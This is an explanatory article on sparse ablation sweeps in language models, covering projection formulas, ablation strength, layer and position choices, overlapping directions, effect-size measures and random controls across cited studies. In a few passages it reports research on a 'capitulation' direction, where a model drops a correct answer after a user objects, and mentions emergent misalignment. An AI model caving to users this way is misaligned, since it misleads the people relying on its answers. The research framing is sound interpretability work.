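# Sparse-ablation sweeps in language models: choosing ablation strength and measuring the effect on held-out data

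## Removing directions from a language model's activations

Sparse ablation is a method for testing whether a language model depends on a particular internal representation. A researcher identifies a small number of directions in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text), subtracts the part of the activations that lies along those directions, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. "Sparse" refers to the small number of directions. The term has no settled definition, and researchers also use the terms "projecting out a direction", "subspace ablation" and "erasure". Researchers target behaviours ranging from the language in which a model answers to its tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. The outcome depends heavily on how much the researcher removes and where, so researchers often run a sweep, which repeats the same test at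 many settings.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, all the layers share one vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer applies a linear map to the residual stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for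 every token that could come next (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The residual stream vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual entries have no special status. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. This is why researchers look for directions rather than deleting individual entries. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so an edit at one layer carries forward to later ones. But later layers can also write the deleted information back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction fitted at layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers of the model.

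### Concepts as directions

A direction is a unit vector v that a researcher takes to represent a concept or behaviour. The dot product h·v gives the component of the residual stream h along v.

Removing a concept by removing a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes as the claim that linear subspaces of a network's representations encode concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which the model's state h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the vector for concept Cᵢ. If this were exactly right, and the concept vectors were mutually perpendicular, a researcher could subtract one concept and leave all the others unchanged.

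Neither condition is safe to assume. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The residual stream also carries far more features than it has dimensions, so features must have overlapping directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that projecting out any k-dimensional subspace destroys some information and does some damage to behaviour, whatever the subspace represents.

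Many concepts need more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all combinations of k directions, and k is its dimension. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and years, in four models. Subspaces with an offset from the origin steered the models (pushed them towards a concept) more reliably, and covered more of each concept, than single directions or subspaces through the origin. This evidence comes from steering, and removal may behave differently.

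The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that do not. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used this method to find a direction for capitulation, where a model reverses a correct answer after the user objects. The paper used only questions that had produced both outcomes, since otherwise the direction might separate hard questions from easy ones instead. Another method trains a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations, and uses its weight vector as the direction. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of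 directions, and the researcher selects the entries that match the concept. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with a concept that has many values. It averaged the activations for each language and extracted the main directions along which the averages differ. Wu and colleagues found that difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive, but their benchmark tested detection and steering, so their results do not show which method suits ablation.

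### The projection formula

To remove one direction, a researcher subtracts from h the part that lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The result has a dot product of zero with v. To remove a subspace, the researcher places k directions of unit length, all perpendicular to one another, in the columns of a matrix U. Such a set is an orthonormal basis. The formula becomes

h' = h − λUUᵀh

Here Uᵀh contains the k dot products, multiplying by U turns them back into a vector, and the scale λ sets how much of that vector to subtract. With one direction and λ = 1, the two formulas are the same.

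Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, with h = (2, 1, 2) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2, so the part of h along v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). A second direction, u = (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to v, and together they span a subspace with k = 2.

| Directions removed | λ | h' | Amount left along v | Length of h' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 3.00 |
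| v | 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2, 2) | 1 | 2.45 |
| v | 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | 2.24 |
| v and u | 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2, 1) | 1 | 1.73 |
| v and u | 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |

The directions have to be perpendicular because subtracting overlapping directions separately removes their shared part twice. Suppose the second direction were w = (1, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 0.6 with v. Subtracting the parts along v and w separately gives (−1.2, −0.6, 2), whose component along v is −1.2 instead of 0. Using an orthonormal basis for the plane spanned by v and w gives the correct answer, (0, 0, 2).

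Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the operation is invertible when 0 ≤ λ < 1. At λ = 0.5, for example, a later layer could in principle recover the original by doubling what remains. Full removal, at λ = 1, is not invertible because it leaves nothing along the chosen directions. The concept may still survive elsewhere in the activations. When Punglia and colleagues fully removed language subspaces and trained new classifiers on the edited activations, the classifiers still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy from what lay outside the subspace. A negative λ amplifies the component, and their reference schedule removes language directions at λ = 0.3 in the middle layers and amplifies them at λ = −0.3 near the output. Zhao and colleagues call λ the ablation strength, although k and the choice of layers and token positions also affect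 how much is removed.

### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

At λ = 1 the projection formula sets the component along v to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. If h·v lies between 1 and 2 on all ordinary prompts, a value of zero is outside anything the later layers processed during training, and the output may degrade for that reason alone. A researcher can put a constant c in place of the removed component instead:

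h' = h − (h·v)v + cv

In mean ablation, c is the average of h·v over a set of reference prompts. If that average were 1.5, mean ablation would turn the example vector into (1.7, 0.6, 2), whereas zero ablation gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). In optimal ablation, c is the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the difference by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing an activation with any constant deletes all of its information about the input, so any damage beyond that caused by the best possible constant must come from spoofing.

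Li and Janson measured how much the replacement value inflates a component's apparent importance in GPT-2-small, an early language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives away an apple, and the model has to supply the name "John". For the median component, optimal ablation added 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value. They ablated whole attention heads and processing blocks, and the share for a single direction could be much smaller, particularly where the activations' average component along that direction is already close to zero. The steering results of Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the problem also affects subspaces, since much of the advantage they found for offset subspaces came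 from the offset rather than the choice of directions.

Neither alternative is free of choices. Both constants come from some set of prompts, and a different set will give a different constant.

### Ablation, steering and the ablation study

Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction, h' = h + αv, whatever the input, while ablation subtracts a multiple that depends on the input. In the example above, h·v is 2, so steering with α = −2 gives the same result as full ablation. At a token position where h·v is 0.5, full ablation leaves zero along v, but the same steering leaves −1.5, which may push the model towards the opposite behaviour.

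Steering and ablation also test different things. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses steering to test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation to test whether the behaviour survives without it. The term "ablation" is not used consistently, however. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to steering with a negative α as well as to projection. Readers need to check which operation a study used, especially because much of the best-documented practice for choosing a strength comes from steering.

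In machine learning, an "ablation study" usually means removing one part of a system, such as a source of training data or a type of layer, retraining the system without it, and comparing the scores. Retraining lets the rest of the network compensate for the missing part. Ablating a direction leaves the weights unchanged, so the later layers process the edited activations without any training to adjust to them.

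### One direction, different answers

An ablation run at only one setting gives a single number, which is hard to interpret on its own. Aamir and Bin Adil removed their capitulation direction at every layer of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, and the rate at which the model reversed correct answers fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). The same procedure had no detectable effect in a smaller Qwen model or in Llama-8B, where the direction had separated the two outcomes less well. Such a null result might mean that the model does not use the representation or that the researcher removed too little of it.

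*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much that second possibility can matter. Jiang trained small networks on tasks with a known internal state, including tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even, and composing permutations. On these two tasks, removing the one direction that a probe had found reduced accuracy above chance by only 0 to 4.9%, which by itself would suggest that the networks did not need it. He then repeatedly removed the probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what remained, until no probe beat chance or he had removed 100 directions. Removing the whole collection reduced accuracy above chance by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The collections were not sparse, averaging between 66 and 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, but removing 32 directions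 was enough to reduce accuracy above chance by 25 to 98%.

Removing more does not always overturn a null result. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its opener lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions indicated, however, that the depth and distance directions do help compute where attention goes.

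In language models, the choice of setting can reverse the sign of the result. Punglia and colleagues tested 37 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, using school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They measured accuracy and a stricter score that counted only correct answers in the language of the question. Without intervention, the model's accuracy was 62.80% and its stricter score was 62.62%. Removing ten language directions at λ = 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, 65.75%, but the stricter score fell to 53.82% because many answers had switched language. Removing one direction at λ = 1 raised both scores, to 64.47% and 64.22%. A researcher who reported only the ten-direction setting could therefore describe a gain of about three points or a loss of about nine, depending on the measure. Running the whole sweep guards against testing only an unlucky setting, but the researcher still has to choose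 one result, and the highest of 37 scores is probably high partly by chance.

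## What a sweep varies: number of directions, scale, layers and positions

A setting in a sweep has four parts: the number of directions k, the scale λ, the layers where the researcher edits the residual stream, and the token positions edited. All four affect ablation strength, but they are not interchangeable. Two settings can move an activation the same distance but leave different information in it, and an ablation that has no effect at one set of layers can change nearly every answer at another.

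### Number of directions and scale

Suppose an activation consists of components of 4 and 3 along two perpendicular directions. Removing the first direction at λ = 1 leaves (0, 3), a distance of 4 from the original. Removing both directions at λ = 0.8 leaves (0.8, 0.6), which is also 4 away. Only the first edit deletes a component completely. After the second, a later layer could recover both components by multiplying by five. This may partly explain why Punglia and colleagues saw their stricter score fall with ten directions at λ = 0.5 and rise with one direction at λ = 1.

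An ablation at scale λ leaves a fraction 1 − λ of each component, so it removes the component completely at λ = 1 and reverses it above that. A component of 2 becomes −1 at λ = 1.5 and −2 at λ = 2. At λ = 2 the activation is a mirror image of the original and has the same length. Results above λ = 1 show how the model behaves with the component reversed, which is closer to steering than to removal.

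Swap experiments provide some evidence on overshooting. A swap exchanges an activation's components along two concepts' directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic swapped concepts such as France and China, then checked whether the model gave China's capital, language or continent. Doubling the size of the edit raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101, out of 192. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the same test on Ouro-2.6B, a small model that passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. Doubling the edit in that model cut the successes from 73 to 14. A swap adds a concept as well as removing one, so these results do not carry over directly to ablation, but they suggest that a scale that works in one model may be far too large for another.

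### Fixed and per-position subspaces

A researcher can remove the same directions from every activation or choose new ones at each token position. The first method uses a fixed subspace, given by a matrix U computed in advance. In the second, U depends on the activation, and the researcher usually picks the directions that are most active there. The number of directions removed, k, is not directly comparable between the two methods, because removing ten directions per position can affect hundreds of different directions over a page, rather than the same ten throughout.

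Gurnee and colleagues' ablation on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a detailed example of the per-position method, uses the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens measures how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer's residual stream at the same and later positions, averaged across a thousand text samples. Combining this average with the model's output matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along a token's vector tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

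The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors may span the whole stream, and removing all of them as a fixed subspace could leave nothing. The researchers instead found the ten most active lens vectors (k = 10) at each token position, across a band of layers, and set the activation's projection onto them to zero. They exempted the vectors for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb intermediate reasoning without simply blocking the answer. They estimate that around 25 lens vectors are typically active at a position in the middle layers, so this removes fewer than half of them.

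The paper uses three ablation strengths: light, medium and heavy. It keeps k and λ fixed and varies only the band of layers.

On 50 two-hop questions, the unedited model was nearly perfect, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. One question asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, so the model must identify a spider without naming it. On documents resembling the model's training text, the ablation disturbed most next-token predictions much less. The paper's examples of disrupted predictions depend on an inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the ablated model continued these passages fluently but generically. The two results are hard to compare directly because the first test measures accuracy on questions chosen to need an intermediate step, while the second measures agreement with the unedited model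 across all positions, many of which are easy to predict. Agreement could stay high even if the ablation spoiled most of the difficult predictions.

The researchers then ran fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the ablation on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at heavy strength | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
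| Scores well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Decoding Caesar ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Smaller loss when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without its most active lens vectors, the model can still classify and extract text but loses much of its ability to build and use abstract descriptions of the context. They suggest that the mathematics result arises because written steps hold information the model would otherwise carry internally. Answer format may explain some of the pattern. MMLU and TriviaQA both rely heavily on factual recall, but performance fell only on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce an answer instead of picking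 one from a list.

*JLence*, an unofficial reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, did not find the selective effect with either kind of subspace. In the two Qwen models, per-position removal did not make reasoning collapse, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. In Gemma-2-9b, removing a fixed subspace of 40 directions lowered the reasoning score by 35.6% and scores on more automatic tasks by 17.4%. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered them by 31.8% and 42.9%. *JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models and to its simpler way of selecting directions. Both differed from the original experiment, so the result cannot show which one mattered.

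### Layers and token positions

Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower band of layers to test how models describe their own experience. They removed ten vectors per position (k = 10) only in layers 38–54, where layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. This band is the first third of the range, layers 38–92, in which they found that the lens vectors carry meaningful content. A larger k or later layers tended to make the responses incoherent, and a score for experiential language means little for an incoherent response. With k = 10 in layers 38–54, the score fell sharply in three Claude models, while other perturbations of the same size left it close to normal. They excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 because it lost coherence before its descriptions changed in kind. The fourteen-task results and the experience results therefore come from different interventions, although both use k = 10.

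The choice of layers can also determine which behaviour changes. In another experiment, the researchers used 63 sentences that each implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the single lens vector for France in layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in layers 38–54 barely affected naming the country, but made the model roughly five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Measuring only naming would therefore have shown almost no effect in the earlier layers.

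Widening the band of layers also changes the effect of λ. If a researcher ablates the same direction with strength λ at m successive layers, and the layers in between write nothing along it, a fraction (1 − λ)ᵐ of the component remains. At λ = 0.25, ten layers leave about 6%. At λ = 2, two layers restore the original component because the second reversal cancels the first. Real layers write along the direction, so the formula is only a rough guide, but λ is hard to interpret without knowing the number of layers.

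Wang and Reid provide the clearest evidence that the number of directions and the choice of layers interact. They counted how many of each model's correct answers remained correct after ablation. One version of the ablation removed a single lens vector, for the concept the prompt was about, and the other removed the ten vectors at each layer and position that together best reconstructed the activation. Besides Ouro, they tested Huginn-0125, which repeats a core of four layers sixteen times, and Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional model with 64 layers.

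| Model and where the ablation applied | Correct after removing one direction | Correct after removing ten per position |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, second pass only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, last pass only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, second to fourth passes | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, an earlier group of repetitions | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, the last group of repetitions | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
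| Huginn, all three groups tested | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Qwen, middle layers | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |

In Ouro's second pass, removing one direction had no effect because later passes rebuilt the missing content from the context, but they could not rebuild it after the wider ablation. In Huginn, the wider ablation made almost no difference at the earlier repetitions. Huginn receives its encoded input again at every repetition, and the effects of an edit fade after about two repetitions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of directions, since the two versions also selected their directions differently. However, removing ten vectors for random tokens left at least 88% of the answers correct in all three models.

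Token positions matter because attention copies information between them. If a researcher ablates a direction only at the last position, a later layer can still copy the same information from an earlier position. Wang and Reid edited every position by default. In one test they edited only part of the prompt, which they describe as more conservative because the edit could affect the answer only through attention. When a model generates text, the researcher also has to decide whether to ablate the direction at each new token or only in the prompt.

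Editing the weights removes the choice of positions. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the removal formula to columns of the model's weight matrices, which changes what those columns contribute at every position. The scale is λ in the paper's method section and α in its experiments, so a reader comparing sweeps has to check the formula as well as the symbol.

### Overlapping directions

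"Remove each direction" is ambiguous when directions overlap. The overlap between two unit vectors is their dot product, also called their cosine, and it can be large for lens vectors. In Ouro, Wang and Reid measured an average cosine of 0.36 between the vectors for different countries and 0.67 between those for different months.

Take two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6 and the activation h = v₁ + v₂. Its component along each vector is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. A researcher could remove the vectors in three ways:

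| Procedure | Result | Along v₁ | Along v₂ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | v₁ + v₂ | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| Subtract both projections at once | −0.6v₁ − 0.6v₂ | −0.96 | −0.96 | 1.07 |
| Remove v₁, then v₂ | −0.6v₁ + 0.36v₂ | −0.38 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Remove the span of v₁ and v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with v and w, subtracting both projections at once subtracts too much, and here it reverses the activation's direction. Removing the directions one after the other clears the component along v₂, but subtracting the projection onto v₂ puts back a negative component along v₁, and reversing the order would give a different result. Only removing the span of v₁ and v₂ clears both components.

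The error from simultaneous subtraction grows quickly with k. If ten unit vectors have a cosine of 0.6 between every pair and h is their sum, the component of h along each vector is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. Subtracting all ten projections at once gives −5.4h, which points the opposite way from h and is more than five times as long. A researcher who made this mistake might attribute the resulting damage to the removal of the concepts.

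Gurnee and colleagues write in the main text that the ablation zeroes the projection onto each of the ten vectors. In the appendix that formally defines the lens space, they project onto the span and state that the interventions use the remainder. This suggests that they removed the span, although they do not discuss the ten-vector ablation in that appendix. Wang and Reid explicitly state that they removed the span, using an orthonormal basis that they computed from an unedited run.

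Overlap also means that choosing the ten highest-ranked vectors (k = 10) can remove far fewer than ten concepts. When Wang and Reid listed the eight highest-ranked tokens at each layer and position, 30 to 37% of the lists contained two tokens that differed only in capitalisation or in being singular or plural. This fell to 0.1 to 0.3% when they selected vectors one at a time, accounting for what each explained before selecting the next.

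### Comparable units of strength

The values of k and λ do not show how much the ablation changed an activation. Settings are easier to compare by the size of the change divided by the length of the original activation, ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖, or by the share of the activation's squared length that the ablation removed.

In the earlier example of h = (2, 1, 2), the activation has a length of 3 and a component of 2 along v. Full removal changes the activation by 67% of its length and reduces its squared length from 9 to 5, a loss of 44%. At λ = 2 the change is 133% of the length, but the squared length is still 9, so the loss in squared length is a misleading measure for any λ above 1.

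Many papers report the share of variance instead, which leaves out the activations' average value. Suppose the component along v is 1 at half of the token positions and 2 at the other half. Its average square is 2.5, but its variance is only 0.25. Zero ablation removes the average as well as the variation, so the variance would understate the size of the edit by a factor of ten. Variance is the right measure for mean ablation, which leaves the average in place.

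The same k can account for very different shares of the activation's variance in different models. Wang and Reid reconstructed activations from lens vectors, and their figures imply that 25 vectors accounted for about 4% of the variance in Qwen, 6% in Huginn and 17% in Ouro. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the typical number of active lens vectors explained at most 10% more variance than random vectors. An ablation that nearly eliminated two-hop accuracy may therefore have removed only a modest share of the activation at each layer, though it did so across a whole band of layers. Measuring ablations by the share they remove would not show whether equal shares have equal effects in different models.

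### Designing the grid

A grid is the list of values that a sweep tries on each axis. It should include λ = 0, where the ablation should reproduce the unedited model's output exactly. If it does not, the code is changing something else. *JLence* ran a similar check on its lens. It substituted a matrix that should have made no difference and confirmed that the output changed by exactly zero.

The range should run from settings with no detectable effect to settings that clearly damage the model. If a sweep stops before the model is damaged and finds nothing, the ablation may have been too weak. For λ, the natural range for removal is 0 to 1, and a researcher who goes above 1 should report those settings separately as reversals.

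Doubling k at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) covers a wide range with six values and spaces them most closely at the low end, where one more direction makes the largest proportional difference. Even steps in λ work well at a single layer but badly across a wide band of layers. By the formula above, λ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 across ten layers would leave about 6%, 0.1% and then almost nothing, so the last three are almost the same setting. To leave 75%, 50% and 25%, λ would need to be roughly 0.03, 0.07 and 0.13.

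A model with 32 layers has 528 possible bands of consecutive layers, so most sweeps can try only a few, such as the early, middle and late thirds and the whole model.

Crossing the axes multiplies the number of settings. Six values of k, four nonzero values of λ, four bands and three choices of positions make 288 settings, plus one shared zero point. With 200 prompts, the ablations alone require 57,600 responses, and a control at every setting requires another 57,600. Varying one axis at a time from a reference setting would take only 14 settings, but it would miss interactions between axes. A researcher who began with one direction in Ouro's second pass would find no effect, and might discard those layers before trying the ten directions that changed 36 of 42 answers. As a compromise, a smaller sweep could cross only k and the layer band at λ = 1, which makes 24 settings, and vary λ and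 the positions at a few of them.

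## What counts as the effect: baselines, random controls and general damage

A sweep produces a score for every setting, such as the percentage of questions the ablated model answers correctly. Researchers calculate the effect size by comparing each score with a baseline, usually the unedited model's score. A lower score may mean the model relied on the concept, but removing almost anything from an activation can lower a score. Researchers therefore also run control ablations and measure general damage, the loss of abilities unrelated to the concept.

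### Five ways to express one result

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. The unedited model gets 170 right (85%) and the ablated model gets 110 right (55%). Under a matched random control, which applies the same ablation to random directions, the model gets 164 right (82%). The average natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option is −0.25 without ablation, −0.95 with it and −0.30 under the control.

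| Effect size | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | clean − ablated | 85 − 55 = 30 percentage points |
| Drop relative to chance | (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance) | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Change in log-probability | ablated − clean | −0.95 − (−0.25) = −0.70 |
| Difference from the control | control − ablated | 82 − 55 = 27 percentage points |
| Ratio to the control | (clean − ablated) / (clean − control) | 30 / 3 = 10 |

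The raw difference in accuracy is the easiest measure to read, but a 30-point drop can mean different things on different tests. On yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, a fall from 85% to 55% removes 86% of the accuracy above chance. Dividing the drop by the unedited model's distance from chance makes tests comparable, and Jiang's results for small networks use this measure. It becomes unstable when the unedited model barely beats guessing. On four-option questions, a fall from 28% to 26% is a 67% drop relative to chance, although the model gets only four fewer answers right out of 200. The measure can also exceed 100%. A fall from 85% to 10% on the same questions would give 125%, which probably means that the model has stopped producing valid answers.

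Log-probability can show an effect too weak to change any answers, which accuracy would miss. In the example, a change of −0.70 means the typical probability of the correct option halved, from 0.78 to 0.39. But the average is sensitive to extreme cases. If the log-probability of one correct answer fell to −20 and the other 199 stayed the same, the average would fall by about 0.1. General damage also lowers log-probability, because a damaged model spreads its probability over more options. Subtracting the log-probability of a particular wrong answer from that of the correct one helps, because any change that affects both equally cancels out.

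Some experiments, including Wang and Reid's, use only questions that the unedited model answered correctly. The baseline is then 100%, so the score can only fall. If the model samples its answers at random, it would get some of these questions wrong on a second run even without an ablation. For example, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get only about 80% of them right again. Comparing the ablation with a control on the same questions removes this problem, because both start from the same selected set. In Wang and Reid's experiment, removing the direction for an unrelated word left every answer correct in all three models, so random variation cannot explain their results.

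### Why ratios to the control mislead

The ratio to the control often gives the most impressive number, but its denominator can depend on a handful of answers. In the example, the ablated model always loses 60 answers. The table shows what happens if the control loses fewer than six:

| Answers lost under the control | Difference from the control | Ratio to the control |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.0 points | 10 |
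| 2 | 29.0 points | 30 |
| 1 | 29.5 points | 60 |
| 0 | 30.0 points | undefined |

A change of five answers out of 200 moves the ratio from 10 to 60, but moves the difference by only 2.5 points. The ratio also doesn't show how large the effect is. If an ablation loses ten answers and its control loses one, the ratio is again 10, but the effect is only a sixth of the original.

Ratios can also grow with model size for purely arithmetic reasons. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed directions for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and formality, from 29 language models. Henry then measured how well the final layer separated sentences that express the concept from sentences that do not, using the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the spread within the groups. Removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing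 a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio of the first reduction to the second was 2,552.

Most of that ratio comes from the number of dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so its expected squared overlap with any concept direction is 1/d. Henry's models had between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, which gives an expected overlap of 0.195% to 0.020%, and the measured 0.07% falls within this range. Dividing an effect by roughly 1/d multiplies it by about d, so an ablation that reduced separation by 60% would have a ratio of about 600 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and about 2,400 in one with 4,000. In Henry's data, doubling a model's width roughly doubled the ratio.

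Henry therefore treats the ratio as a description and relies on a comparison that does not depend on width. Removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of ten random directions in each of 472 combinations of model and concept. This count leaves out 21 combinations, mostly in GPT-2 models, where removing the concept direction did not reduce separation. Ten random directions are too few to settle any single combination, since an arbitrary direction would come first out of eleven about 9% of the time, but the consistency across hundreds of combinations is much stronger evidence. Henry measured only separation inside the activations and did not test whether the models' behaviour changed.

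### Matching the number of directions

The simplest control removes the same number of directions, k, at the same layers and token positions. It tests whether removing any k directions would harm the model's performance equally.

Wang and Reid's random-token control for their ten-direction ablation was of this kind and used the same ten tokens throughout. Qwen3.6-27B kept 97% of its correct answers under the control and 64% under the ablation, a difference of 33 points. The control also did little harm in the other two models, so removing an arbitrary set of ten lens vectors does not explain the ablation's effect.

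Even with these controls, some of the gap between 64% and 97% may come from the size of the edit rather than the content of the vectors. Wang and Reid chose the ten target vectors because they accounted for as much of each activation as possible, whereas the control vectors had no particular relation to it. Ablating the target vectors therefore almost certainly removed more of the activation.

A similar problem affects the attention experiment by Sharma and colleagues. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, while blocking the link between a closing bracket and its opener lowered it by 97 points. That link carried about 98% of the attention and all the others together carried about 2%, so the two edits removed very different amounts of information even though each blocked one link.

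The layers being compared also have to be at a similar depth. Henry compared removing a concept at the layer where separation peaks with removing it at later layers where the concept's direction has mostly stopped rotating. The later layers gave the larger reduction in separation in 341 of 493 combinations (69%). But Henry measured separation at the final layer, so a later edit leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When compared with other layers at a similar depth, these later layers gave the larger reduction in only 263 combinations (53%), no better than chance.

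### Matching the size of the change

A control can also move each activation as far as the target ablation does, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used size-matched controls when they tested how models describe their own experience. They calibrated each control separately at every layer and token position. Several controls used a dictionary of directions taken either from activations on unrelated text or from a sparse autoencoder. At each position, these controls weakened the activation along the one or ten dictionary directions that best matched it. In one version, the researchers first subtracted the main lens-vector components from every dictionary entry so that the control would not repeat the target ablation.

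When the models narrated their stream of consciousness, the ablation lowered the score for experiential language, while the main controls barely changed it. The size of the edit is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. On direct questions about the models' experience, the ablation had a smaller effect, but still larger than that of the controls.

Gurnee and colleagues used a more specific control in their experiment on naming countries. The control made an equally large edit along the vector for another concept in the same category, instead of the implied concept, such as France. This had a significantly smaller effect on how often the model gave the answer it was supposed to avoid, so the result depends on which country's vector the researchers suppress. The control also addresses the selection problem described above, which arises here because the researchers kept only the 63 items on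 which the unedited model both named and avoided the concept correctly.

The fourteen-task experiment has another kind of control, which removes random directions across the medium band of layers to test whether deleting arbitrary directions there is harmful in itself.

Matching the size of the change works badly with random directions. Suppose the target ablation removes a component of 5, but the activation has a component of only 0.1 along a random direction. Removing that component completely moves the activation by only 0.1. Moving it by 5 would take λ = 50 and leave a component of −4.9 where the model normally has 0.1. Such a change is steering, and it can cause harm through spoofing. Weakening the activation along directions it already uses, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is much closer to a like-for-like comparison.

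### When the random control does more harm

A random control can also do more damage than the target, as Sharma and colleagues found in their bracket-matching transformers. They removed the subspace that a probe had used to read the distance between brackets, and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for a model with a 64-dimensional residual stream.

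| Directions removed (k) | Distance subspace | Random subspace | Target drop minus control drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 | −19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 | −29.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 | −47.0 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 | −30.9 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 | −29.3 |

A negative difference means that the distance subspace overlapped less with whatever the model needed for the task than a typical random subspace did. Removing the distance subspace can still lower accuracy, as it did by 1.5 points at k = 8. Reporting only the difference from the control would hide this, so the accuracy drops from both the distance ablation and the random control belong in the results.

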